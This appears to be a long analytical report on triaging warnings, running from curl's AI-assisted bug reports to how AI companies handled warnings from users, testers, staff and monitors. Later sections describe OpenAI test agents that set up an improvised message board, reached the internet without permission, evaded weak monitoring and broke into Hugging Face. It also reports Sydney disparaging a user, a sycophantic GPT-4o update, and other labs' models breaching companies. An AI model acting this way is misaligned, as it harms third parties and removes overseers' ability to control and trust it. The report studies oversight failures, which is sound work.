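Other evidence suggests that the rewards were not the main cause of the rubbish reports. Stenberg suspected that the people who sent them were after the money. He may have been right about some of them, and ending the rewards may have driven those people away.

On 4 February, days after the rewards ended, he posted that early data suggested the decision "may not make much difference", but at January's pace only about five reports would have arrived in the first four days. The volume kept rising after the rewards ended, which is stronger evidence. An audience member at his talk also said that their project's security reports had risen by 600 per cent, although it had never paid rewards.

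In a poll that Stenberg ran and called unscientific, people from more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same improvement as curl. Those projects probably did not all drop a reward in the same few months. Better AI tools, or reporters learning to use them properly, would explain why quality rose in so many places at once. The curl project also moved its reporting from the HackerOne platform to GitHub and back again during this period. Because these changes happened so close together, nobody can say how much each contributed.

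### When a record goes out of date

A company that studied curl's reports in January 2026 could have concluded, with good evidence, that AI-assisted reports were nearly always wrong. By April that conclusion was badly out of date. The accuracy of a group of reporters can change as different people join and their tools change. One person's record can also become outdated, but the record of a group such as "first-time reporters" or "people who use AI" can become outdated even if no individual improves.

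An average over the whole record is slow to show a change in how often reports are right. Suppose a triage team has confirmed 8 of its 200 old reports, or 4 per cent. The true rate then jumps to 16 per cent, and 30 new reports arrive each month. After a month the team has confirmed 5 of the new reports, but its overall average has risen only to 5.7 per cent. The average would take more than six months to reach 10 per cent.

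The new month's results are much more informative on their own. If the true rate were still 4 per cent, the chance of at least 5 correct reports out of 30 would be under 1 per cent. So a team should keep checking reports, compare recent results with older ones, and give the older ones less weight when the two disagree.

The accuracy of reports can also fall. Someone who relied during 2025 on curl's earlier rate of one correct report in six would have trusted the average report far too much.

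### Real problems that are not vulnerabilities

A confirmation rate depends on what the recipient counts as a correct report. In spring 2026, curl received the results of a scan by Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic had developed but withheld from general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. The results listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), the security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, which was of low severity. Three were false positives because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the team considered the fifth "just a bug".

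The word "confirmed" in that list meant only that the model was confident. A triage team that accepted the sender's label as confirmation would have counted every finding as correct, instead of one in five. But the scan also described about twenty ordinary bugs, almost all of them real. The model was better at finding mistakes in the code than at identifying which of them mattered for security.

A larger test in November had a similar result. Anthropic's automated scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, or 11 per cent, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The change recommended in the remaining report would have introduced the vulnerability it described. So 41 of the 45 reports identified something that needed fixing, even though 40 of the 45 were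 wrong to claim a vulnerability. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for a minor vulnerability, so the 11 per cent is not directly comparable with the 15 to 16 per cent in April.

About 43 per cent of the project's other reports in 2026 had turned out to be ordinary bugs. If that share also applied in April, well over half of the reports were about a real problem. An AI company that records only "safety flaw" or "no safety flaw" would not distinguish harmless malfunctions from invented ones. A user who mistakes a harmless malfunction for a dangerous one has still noticed something real, and deserves a better record than someone who made up a report.

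Established sources had no obvious advantage over strangers. Trail of Bits, a well-known security firm working with OpenAI, had an engineer examine curl for a week. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* that the firm had listed 22 issues and the project was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability. That share is lower than the average for all reports that spring, though the firm may not have claimed that every issue was a vulnerability, and the maintainers may have accepted more of them later.

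A source's average accuracy is also a poor guide to its best report. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the same scanning service to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years. Under certain conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The curl team confirmed the report within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. A maintainer who ignored the scanner because most of its claims are wrong would have missed this vulnerability.

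### What false alarms cost

The most direct effect of wrong reports is lost staff time. If one report in six is right, a team checks five wrong reports for each vulnerability it finds, compared with 24 if one in 25 is right. If each check takes three hours (an illustrative figure), the time spent on wrong reports rises from 15 hours per vulnerability to 72.

A better confirmation rate doesn't help much if the volume of reports also grows. By May 2026, curl was receiving reports at four to five times the 2024 rate. If it had received 100 reports in 2024, about 83 would have been wrong. At the new pace it would receive 400 to 500 a year, and about 340 to 420 of those would not be vulnerabilities, even though the confirmation rate is nearly the same.

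The correct reports were also exhausting to handle, because each one needed a fix and a public notice. Stenberg was already working 50-hour weeks before the surge. In May he wrote that he spent almost all his days on security reports, that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and that he worried about his colleagues. He later called the flood of good reports a much harder problem than the flood of bad ones had been. A company that blames its backlog entirely on unreliable outside reporters may therefore find that the backlog doesn't shrink when the reports become more accurate.

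Overload led the curl project to stop accepting vulnerability reports in July from everyone, including people with excellent records. Stenberg (2026) had announced the break in June in *curl summer of bliss*. He judged it a success. The maintainers recovered, no emergency arose, and he received only one report by private email, which he ignored. He also admitted that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited. The serious vulnerability from September would have waited up to a month if its finder had tried to report it in July.

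Rejecting a report can also take time. In December 2025 the project fixed a bug but declined to call it a vulnerability, because an attack would have required a series of unlikely conditions. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the body that decides such disputes. MITRE asked the maintainers for their reasons in February, May and June before it agreed with them. If a team wrongly accepts a report, people outside the team lose time too. Stenberg notes that each vulnerability curl publishes creates work for security teams all over the world.

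Corporate investigators may be under similar strain. NAVEX recorded its highest ever number of reports per employee in 2025, while the median time to close a case rose from 21 days to 28. NAVEX can't say what caused the delay, but it also affects reporters who are right.

### Crying wolf

False alarms can also weaken the response to later, true alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) measured something close to this in *Association between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. They filmed nurses for 210 hours, during which bedside monitors raised about 5,000 alarms. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87 per cent in intensive care and 99 per cent on the ordinary ward required no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had faced more of these no-action alarms in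 the previous two hours.

The analysis accounted for differences between nurses, so the slow responses didn't simply come from a few slow people. But a nurse with many alarms may also have had sicker patients, and the study could not fully separate fatigue from workload. It measured delay, not harm to patients.

Responding somewhat more slowly is reasonable. If 99 alarms in 100 need no action, a nurse who drops everything for each one will neglect other work. But the nurse will also respond more slowly to the alarm that does matter. Similarly, engineers at an AI company who receive alerts from a monitor all day could start skimming them, and may then also skim a report from a user who has never sent a false alarm.

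### Filtering by sender

An overloaded team may want to reject some senders before reading their reports. Stenberg first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. He also banned reporters, but anyone could open a new account the next day. Public shaming discouraged some reporters.

Bans and shaming can save time when a few persistent people cause most of the trouble, but they are hardest on people who care about their reputation. A careless reporter with a disposable account loses little, while a student who has found something odd may not report it for fear of making an honest but embarrassing mistake.

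Stenberg rejects a complete ban on AI-assisted reports because a vulnerability is just as dangerous to users whether a person or an AI model found it. A ban would have looked sensible in January 2026, if anyone could have enforced it, but by autumn every one of the hundreds of reports that curl had received over several months involved AI to some extent. Banning them would have spared curl nearly all of the work of handling reports, but it would also have kept out nearly all of the discoveries.

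Reputation scores are more flexible because they rank reporters by how their past reports turned out. But Stenberg (2026), in *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, writes that most reports to projects like curl come from people who have never reported to the project. Suppose newcomers send 70 of every 100 reports and are right 14 per cent of the time, while known reporters are right 20 per cent of the time. Accepting only known reporters would save 70 checks but miss about 10 of the roughly 16 real vulnerabilities.

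The filter would do less damage if newcomers were almost always wrong, but curl's figures make that unlikely. If newcomers sent 70 per cent of the reports and were never right, known reporters would have to be right more than half the time for 16 per cent of all reports to be right. The professional and automated reviews of curl in 2026 were right far less often than that.

Scores also go out of date. Someone who sent three bad reports in 2025 may have a much better tool a year later, but a strict filter would leave them in the feedback trap, along with every newcomer. A team that uses scores only to decide which reports to read first saves less time, but it can still reach a newcomer's report if the queue is short enough.

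A reader commenting below Brockmeier's article proposed an entry fee instead. Reporters would pay $10 and receive $20 if the project accepted their report. Someone who cared only about the money wouldn't send a report unless they thought it had at least an even chance of being accepted. This would stop people from submitting whatever an AI model produced, and the fees could pay for some of the checking.

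The fee would also stop many good reports. When one report in six is right, the average reporter would lose nearly $7, and people who found real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities would lose their $10. The fee might keep out a careful but unsure newcomer and admit an overconfident one. It would be a bigger obstacle to a teenager, to someone in a poor country or to an anonymous reporter who can't pay without revealing a name. A user who has just lost files to an AI agent is unlikely to pay to tell the company. The recipient would also earn money from every rejection, which would give whoever judges the reports a reason to reject them.

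Stenberg advises judging the report instead of the person. He asks for a short explanation in the reporter's own words and a script that reproduces the problem. AI tools have made such scripts much easier to produce, so this requirement now excludes fewer inexperienced people, though it still excludes some, such as the bookkeeper with the deleted folder. The fake report from 2025 also came with an apparent demonstration, so somebody has to run the script, not just look at it.

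## How have AI companies received warnings from users, testers and outside researchers?

Outsiders seldom learn how AI companies decide which reports to look at first. Most of the known cases come from journalists, from people who felt badly treated after reporting a problem, or from companies explaining a failure. These cases probably make the companies look worse than they are, because a problem that an engineer confirms and fixes within a day rarely makes the news. But they also leave out accurate warnings that a company dismissed and never revisited, which makes the companies look better.

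### A forum post about Bing

On 23 November 2022, over two months before Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on the company's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), she wrote that when she told the chatbot she might report it, it replied that no one would listen to her or believe her. Fortune, which published the article, could not confirm that the replies were genuine. But they resembled those that journalists and other users received after the launch in February 2023, and Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing.

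Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, reports that a customer service representative replied on the forum that she wasn't sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about Bing. After the launch, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, said nobody had complained during the year in which the company tested Sydney in several markets. He later conceded that his team's analysis seemed to have missed some complaints.

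The AI expert Gary Marcus took the post as a sign that Microsoft had known in November how the chatbot could behave and had launched it anyway. Microsoft replied that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, and that the lessons had helped shape the new Bing. The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* partly supports the company, reporting that Microsoft spent months adjusting its models to fix disturbing replies, including some that users had posted on the forum as early as November.

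These accounts are hard to reconcile, because in one Microsoft spent months fixing replies that, according to the other, nobody had complained about. Microsoft's engineers may have found the same behaviour in another way, or Parakhin may not have known what they were working on. Either the engineers had seen the complaints, in which case Microsoft believed the warning but launched before the repair worked, or the warning never got beyond the forum.

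Gupta's standing probably had little to do with the representative's reply. The reply shows no sign of disbelief, and the representative didn't seem to know what Sydney was, so she could hardly pass the post to the people who ran it.

Microsoft also went ahead with the launch despite a warning from a source with far more standing. OpenAI, its partner and the supplier of the underlying technology, had warned it about rushing GPT-4 into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Business Today (2023) relays. Low status alone therefore can't explain why warnings didn't stop the launch. Marcus suspected that Microsoft was trying to gain ground on Google, which would have been a reason to set aside warnings from anyone.

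Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the Indian tests but later confirmed that it had, according to Madhyamam, which also reports that the test bypassed a safety board the two companies had set up together. The confirmation does not establish which model produced the replies Gupta saw, but it weakens the argument that she was talking to an older one. If she was, Microsoft would have had a fair reason to give her post less weight, because the older model's faults would be weak evidence about the new one.

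Microsoft also had good reason to think that a chatbot might turn hostile. In 2016 it had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, within 24 hours because it was posting racist and sexist messages. When a problem is already that likely, even an unclear forum post justifies searching the test conversations for similar replies. Matsakis thinks executives can be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts, but should have known that chatbots tend to misbehave when users provoke them. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said after the launch that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". If he was right, users' reports from the Indian test were among the few ways to discover them in time.

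### An update that "felt" slightly off

In April 2025, experts inside OpenAI had doubts about an update the company was preparing for GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

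OpenAI's offline evaluations and A/B tests of the update generally looked good. The offline evaluations scored the model on prepared sets of questions. In the A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their reactions with those to the old one. Experienced model designers also talked to the model at length, in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

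OpenAI's managers had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding the update back. They launched it because the users in the tests had liked it, and the rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers had standing, since OpenAI chose them for their judgement and gave them time with every new model before launch. Their evidence had low standing because it was a feeling, weighed against numerical results. OpenAI's procedures reinforced this difference, because a poor result on certain safety evaluations could block a launch, but the company had no such rule for behaviour that experts merely found odd.

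The test results were also weaker evidence than they looked. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, so good results on them were little evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the A/B tests also measured. Because people often like flattery, a model trained on those ratings could learn to flatter users, and was then likely to do well in the A/B tests.

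Suppose, for illustration, that one update in twenty is seriously sycophantic, and that testers are three times as likely to feel uneasy about such an update as about a sound one. Their unease then raises the probability of a problem from 5 to about 14 per cent. If users approve of 90 per cent of sycophantic updates and 70 per cent of sound ones, a good A/B result raises it further, to about 17 per cent. A manager who assumes that a good A/B result is one-fifth as likely for a sycophantic update as for a sound one will instead put the probability at about 3 per cent. The estimates differ only because the manager makes a different assumption about the A/B test.

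OpenAI's decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. If the testers felt that something was off before most launches, their unease was nearly worthless as a warning. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account doesn't include what the testers thought of the others. But before deciding whether to launch, OpenAI could have spent a few days asking the uneasy testers which conversations had bothered them and comparing the old and new versions on similar ones. That would have been much less disruptive than a public rollback.

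OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give spot checks more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release. These promises remove the formal obstacle to blocking a launch on qualitative evidence, but managers still have to decide how much unease justifies doing so.

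### Complaints about Claude Code

Users can correctly notice a problem but misidentify it. In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had got worse. The complaints were hard to act on. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes one user who found the tool "superficial and stupid" and another who wasn't sure whether Anthropic had weakened it or it couldn't cope with long, mixed tasks. Others speculated that the company was trying to save money.

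After investigating for about a month, Anthropic traced the reports to three separate changes, described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026). On 4 March, it had reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning because some users were waiting too long for answers. A bug introduced on 26 March made the tool keep losing its record of why it had done things. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. It reversed the first change after 34 days, fixed the bug after 15 and withdrew the instruction after four.

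The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* explains why Anthropic was slow to see the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague decline that was hard to tell from normal variation. The company's own tests had found only slightly worse results after the first change. The third change looked harmful only when the company ran a broader set of tests, which showed a 3 per cent drop in quality.

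The users' reputation as a group may also have made their complaints seem less credible. In 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied having changed it significantly. Someone who remembered that dispute had reason to expect another like it. But Anthropic's account doesn't show that its engineers reasoned this way, and the company did investigate complaints that came with little evidence from people it mostly didn't know.

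Anthropic might have found the causes sooner by sorting the complaints according to how people were using the model. People who read that a tool has got worse start to notice its mistakes, so a thousand social media posts are far from a thousand independent reports. But this effect should be about equal for all users. If complaints rise sharply among people who resume old sessions, and not among those who use the same model through Anthropic's API, suggestion is a poor explanation. The three changes did not affect the API. A reporting form that records the version and the means of access makes this comparison possible.

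Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. Many had been using internal test versions, so their failure to notice a problem was poor evidence that customers didn't have one. The company also said it would release some changes gradually and test every change to the tool's instructions more broadly. The problems affected quality rather than safety, and many paying customers had pointed them out, so a single user who reports something dangerous can't count on the same effort.

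### Two reports of leaked conversations

Chatbots create a triage problem that older software didn't have. If ChatGPT shows a user what looks like a stranger's private file, it may have leaked real data or invented the file. The two can look identical to the user, and OpenAI has received a report of each kind.

On 29 May 2025, a researcher using the name requilence emailed OpenAI's disclosure address to report that he had seen answers meant for other users. He received only an automated reply, even after sending a reminder in June. On 15 July he published a warning without technical details, and OpenAI's security team contacted him the next morning, 48 days after his report. According to requilence (2025), the company explained that no user's conversation had leaked, and that a long audio file could reach the model as an empty request, which the model then answered with random but fluent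 text.

He had argued his case carefully. One answer analysed the finances of an obscure company in Kazakhstan, and when he asked for the same report without a web search, ChatGPT replied that it had no such figures. He later noticed that most of the figures were suspiciously round and didn't match public records, and he apologised for calling it a leak. He had still found a real bug, because a user who submits a recording should get a transcript or an error message, not invented text. OpenAI had fixed the bug by the time it replied to him.

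In *URGENT*, Adam Uzonyi (2026), who runs a programming school, describes telling OpenAI through its bug bounty platform that ChatGPT had shown him another person's medical information. A reviewer closed the report as "not reproducible" and asked for more evidence, and the platform marked a related submission as a duplicate. After he filed again, OpenAI reopened the case because a broader internal review had confirmed the underlying technical issue, which occurred only under narrow conditions. OpenAI then gave the report the highest priority rating and paid him $2,000.

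This is Uzonyi's own account, and it is inconsistent about what OpenAI confirmed. In the summary he writes that the company confirmed the data was another user's, but later he says it did not confirm this, or that the text contained personal information at all. The case therefore shows that OpenAI first rejected a report of a real and serious flaw, but not that a patient's records leaked.

Uzonyi argues that nobody should close such a report just because they can't reproduce it. If a leak appears once in a thousand attempts, ten clean attempts lower the odds that it is real by only about 1 per cent. He recommends that someone with access to the company's records compare the reported text with real data first. This would also have exposed the false alarm, since the records should have shown that the model had received an empty request. Because this check can settle both kinds of report, it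 is more useful than guessing which reporter sounds reliable.

It is unclear how much the reporters' standing mattered. One used a pseudonym and neither was a well-known security expert, but the reviewer who rejected Uzonyi's report gave a reason that concerned the evidence. requilence waited nearly seven weeks for a reply, then received one within a day of his public warning. Publicity seems to have sped up the reply without making his report any more likely to be true, and other researchers may conclude that they should publish sooner.

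### Hacktron's break-in

In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security company, used one of Anthropic's models to help them break into OpenAI's systems as part of OpenAI's bug bounty programme. They reached employees' accounts and OpenAI's private code, then reported what they had found. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, a New York Times article by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, gives the fullest account of how they were received and also covers warnings from OpenAI's own staff. The article discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

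OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote to the researchers that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths, according to the article in DT Next. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, said it felt as if OpenAI was angry with them. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The company's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, thanked the researchers and said OpenAI acts immediately on flaws that independent researchers report to it.

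The dates support him in this case. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* reports that OpenAI fixed its flaw within 14 hours, so the company plainly believed the researchers, whatever Stuckey felt about them.

The researchers were not unknown, either. Hacktron's *Harsh Jaiswal*, a profile of one of the company's founders, mentions earlier rewards of $115,000 from Meta and $50,000 from Apple. Hacktron's *Mohan Pedhapati* lists critical flaws in OpenAI's own browser among his discoveries. The company was describing its own people, but these records make it unlikely that OpenAI was irritated because it thought the researchers were amateurs.

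The dispute seems to have been about the Hacktron researchers' method. To prove what they could do, they submitted a proposed change to OpenAI's private code. *メディア*, Hacktron's own list of press coverage, includes a headline questioning whether the investigation went too far. Hacktron said its researchers stopped once they had access and did not study or download the code. Rai, in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, likewise reports that they did not explore sensitive information.

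OpenAI had some reason to object, because a company can't easily verify that an intruder copied nothing. But companies that ask strangers for proof should expect some to provide it. If the researchers had stopped earlier and only described what an attacker might do next, a triage team could have dismissed those steps as theoretical. Reporters may feel obliged to go further when a company gives less weight to their word. A programme can reduce this pressure by stating exactly how much proof it needs and offering to test the remaining steps itself.

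The small reward is also a poor measure of how seriously OpenAI took the report. According to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026), the $6,500 covered only the flaw in OpenAI's login system, because the break-in at its discussion forum, which runs on another company's software, fell outside the programme's rules. Zhang's *Partnering with OpenAI* later announced that Hacktron's researchers would work with OpenAI's engineers to look for further vulnerabilities, which gives these outside critics an established channel to the company.

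### Objective-See and the help of friends

In September 2026 the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy risks, reported a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app. The flaw gave an attacker on a compromised computer access to the user's entire chat history. Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, told the Times that the report stalled in OpenAI's bug bounty programme. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who were all responsive. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid the foundation $500, which Wardle considered low for such a serious flaw.

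Infobae's *OpenAI corrigió una falla que dejaba expuestas las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that an attacker first had to get malicious software onto the victim's computer, which made the flaw less dangerous than one that works remotely, and that there was no evidence anyone had exploited it. OpenAI recorded the fix on 25 September, so if Wardle's team reported the flaw that month, the company fixed it in less than four weeks. A triage team could reasonably have put more urgent reports first, but that doesn't explain why this one reached the engineers through a message to friends.

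Pusateri's claim of immediate action and Wardle's complaint could both be true. The engineers may have acted as soon as the report reached them, after it had been delayed in the queue. OpenAI acknowledged that it needs to "move faster", and reducing the wait before engineers see a report would be an obvious place to start.

The case comes unusually close to an experiment on standing. The flaw and the main reporter stayed the same, but the response changed when the route did. The comparison is imperfect because a second message may help regardless of who receives it, and Wardle may have explained the flaw better the second time. Still, his expertise apparently did little for him in the bug bounty queue, but it helped when he wrote to people who already knew him.

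Those people had good reason to respond, because someone who passes on a friend's report usually knows whether the friend is careful. They therefore screen the report, much as colleagues may screen the complaints they relay to managers. It makes sense for a reporter with friends inside the company to ask them to pass on a report, but the company can't rely on this because most reporters have nobody to ask.

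Suppose one careful outside reporter in twenty knows somebody at the company. For every accurate report that gets out of the queue because of a personal message, there may be another 19 stuck there whose reporters had nobody to write to. This can be hard to see in the company's records, where the first report will appear as one that staff escalated and fixed. It is therefore useful to find out why the queue failed, as well as to fix the flaw. Otherwise senior staff end up triaging reports from people they know, while reporters without contacts, such as a pharmacist or a bookkeeper, keep waiting in the queue.

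Wardle also found a flaw in the dictation feature of Meta's assistant, Muse, which Meta has fixed. In early October, OpenAI was still reviewing another report from him.

### Limits, rewards and the kinds of report that count

These cases give a few response times, from 14 hours for a fix to 48 days for a first human reply, but no meaningful average and no acceptance rates. The fastest response went to experienced professionals who had shown that they could enter the company's systems, and the slowest to a pseudonymous stranger who was wrong about the leak. A sensible triage team would produce this pattern, but a team that judged reporters only by reputation might produce it too.

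A company can also turn away reporters without judging them. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* describes how Apple, after receiving many poor AI-generated reports, limited how many each researcher could submit and imposed a 30-day waiting period. Bynario, an Italian start-up, used ChatGPT to find a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac, but Apple had blocked it from submitting more reports. Its chief executive put the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000, though the estimate also promotes his company. Apple has since contacted Bynario and lets researchers request a higher limit.

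The limit applied to each researcher separately, unlike curl's summer break, but neither measure distinguished good reports from bad ones. A limit like this most restricts the people who report the most, whether their findings are real or invented. An exception for urgent reports would help only if someone read the requests for exceptions.

OpenAI has raised its top bug bounty payout to $172,000, with bonuses, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The increase addresses Wardle's complaint about payment better than his complaint about the queue, which could grow if higher rewards attract more reports. Staffing may matter more. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* reports that OpenAI had earlier temporarily assigned a quarter of its product engineers to find and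 fix vulnerabilities. They used the company's own AI tools to reproduce reported flaws, which should reduce the work each check takes.

How companies treat a report has also depended on the type of problem it describes, whoever sent it. OpenAI wrote in earlier rules for its bug bounty programme that model safety issues "do not fit well" there, so even a tester with an excellent record could not expect a reward from it for showing that a chatbot encouraged dangerous behaviour. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate programme for safety and abuse risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. This programme concentrates on misuse that could cause tangible harm, so a complaint like Gupta's, about a chatbot that insulted her and told her nobody would believe her, might still not qualify.

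## How have AI companies weighed warnings from their own staff and monitors?

Employees and internal monitors can see much that outsiders can't, and they can warn the company without using a public reporting programme. OpenAI had several such warnings before July 2026, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill with weaker safeguards than it gives its public products, and nobody had instructed them to attack a real company.

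The vaguest warning concerned training. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*, which summarises a Financial Times report, some people with knowledge of the matter claimed that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to a hacking incident. Earlier tests had shown that models could escape their environments. The summary doesn't identify who gave the warning, but later evidence partly supports it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, which may have reinforced the habit.

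### Two employees' emails

Months before the attack, two employees emailed OpenAI's top executives, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to Frenkel and colleagues, whose newspaper saw the messages. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

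The article describes the employees as ignored, but the executives did answer them. They reportedly cited the schedule and didn't dispute that monitoring was weak, so this looks more like inaction than disbelief. The schedule may not have been their real reason, but if they had doubted the warning, they could have said the monitoring was adequate, which would have looked better than citing deadlines.

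The two employees' rank, tenure and department are not public, nor are the names of the executives who replied. If the employees were senior security engineers, the case is no evidence about low-status reporters. Even if they were new hires, their status mattered only if the executives would have delayed the tests for someone more senior.

Staff who went to the board don't seem to have fared much better. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report, describes employees who had raised security concerns with top leaders and directors since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some of them concluded that managers cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after an outsider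 had hacked into the company. These employees had access to the people in charge. However, many of their concerns were about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology, which is a different danger from a model breaking out of a test.

The two employees seem to have been right about the monitoring. OpenAI later wrote that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as internal use of its most advanced models, and had not monitored every run where a model could use tools. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites people who told Reuters that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI didn't monitor by default, and that evaluations produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its sandboxes, the closed-off environments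 where it tests models.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took every security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. Another spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that recent measures showed OpenAI's security programme "doing its job". The company also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. It did not explain in these replies why the executives put the timetable first.

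By contrast, Frenkel and colleagues report that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. The Hugging Face attack had made a dangerous failure easier to believe in, and state officials were investigating the company, so ignoring a warning had become riskier for OpenAI. These changes may explain the decision better than the researchers' standing, which is unlikely to have risen much in a few months. The comparison is loose, because these researchers may have had better evidence or a higher rank than the two employees.

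### From late May to the alert on 27 June

In late May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board that the agents had improvised, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI "knew in late May", though more exactly one team knew. It isn't clear whom the team told, how serious it thought the problem was, or what rank its members held. The team's status, schedule pressure, a misjudgement of severity, or a failure to pass the observation on could therefore explain the lack of an effective response.

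According to Axios, the next warning was an alert from a security monitoring tool on 27 June, which responders traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

The monitor's standing can't easily explain this decision, because the responders investigated its alert and found real behaviour behind it. The staff either misjudged how serious that behaviour was or accepted a risk they understood. Suppose stopping the evaluation for two days would have cost $100,000 and prevented a break-in costing $10 million. Stopping would then have been worthwhile even if a break-in was unlikely, as long as the chance of one was above 1 per cent.

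A deadline may also have influenced the on-call staff, since executives had already told two colleagues that the tests had to go ahead quickly. But there is no direct evidence that the on-call staff were thinking about the schedule. It is also not known whether they had heard about the observations in May. Someone who connected the two would have realised that the agents had kept up their forbidden communication for a month, and that some had been online.

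On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage of an internal service, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. The evaluations then resumed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Yet responders had traced an alert to that board eight days earlier. The leaders never received that report, so the problem at this point was probably a failure to escalate the warning rather than a decision to discount it. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and the activity that led to the attack had begun.

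OpenAI admits in its technical report that, with "the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response. The remark about hindsight is partly fair, because an outsider can't tell how unusual this alert looked without knowing how many others the on-call staff handled in June and how many of them came to nothing. But it took no hindsight to see that agents OpenAI had meant to keep offline had reached the internet. That safeguard had already failed, and OpenAI could have demanded evidence that it was safe to continue.

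OpenAI didn't realise at first that it was responsible for the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and that OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual activity on its systems, and a day later investigators connected this with Hugging Face. OpenAI's Michael Dalton gave more weight to the outside disclosure, saying that staff hadn't realised models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face announced the attack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The two accounts are compatible, since the alert started the investigation and the announcement gave investigators something to connect it with.

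Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models broke into real companies during tests. Both blamed their shared contractor, Irregular, for mistakenly letting the models access the internet. Irregular said it had fixed the problem. These cases show that an established channel can also be wrong, and that one contractor's mistake can affect more than one company.

### Tumbler Ridge

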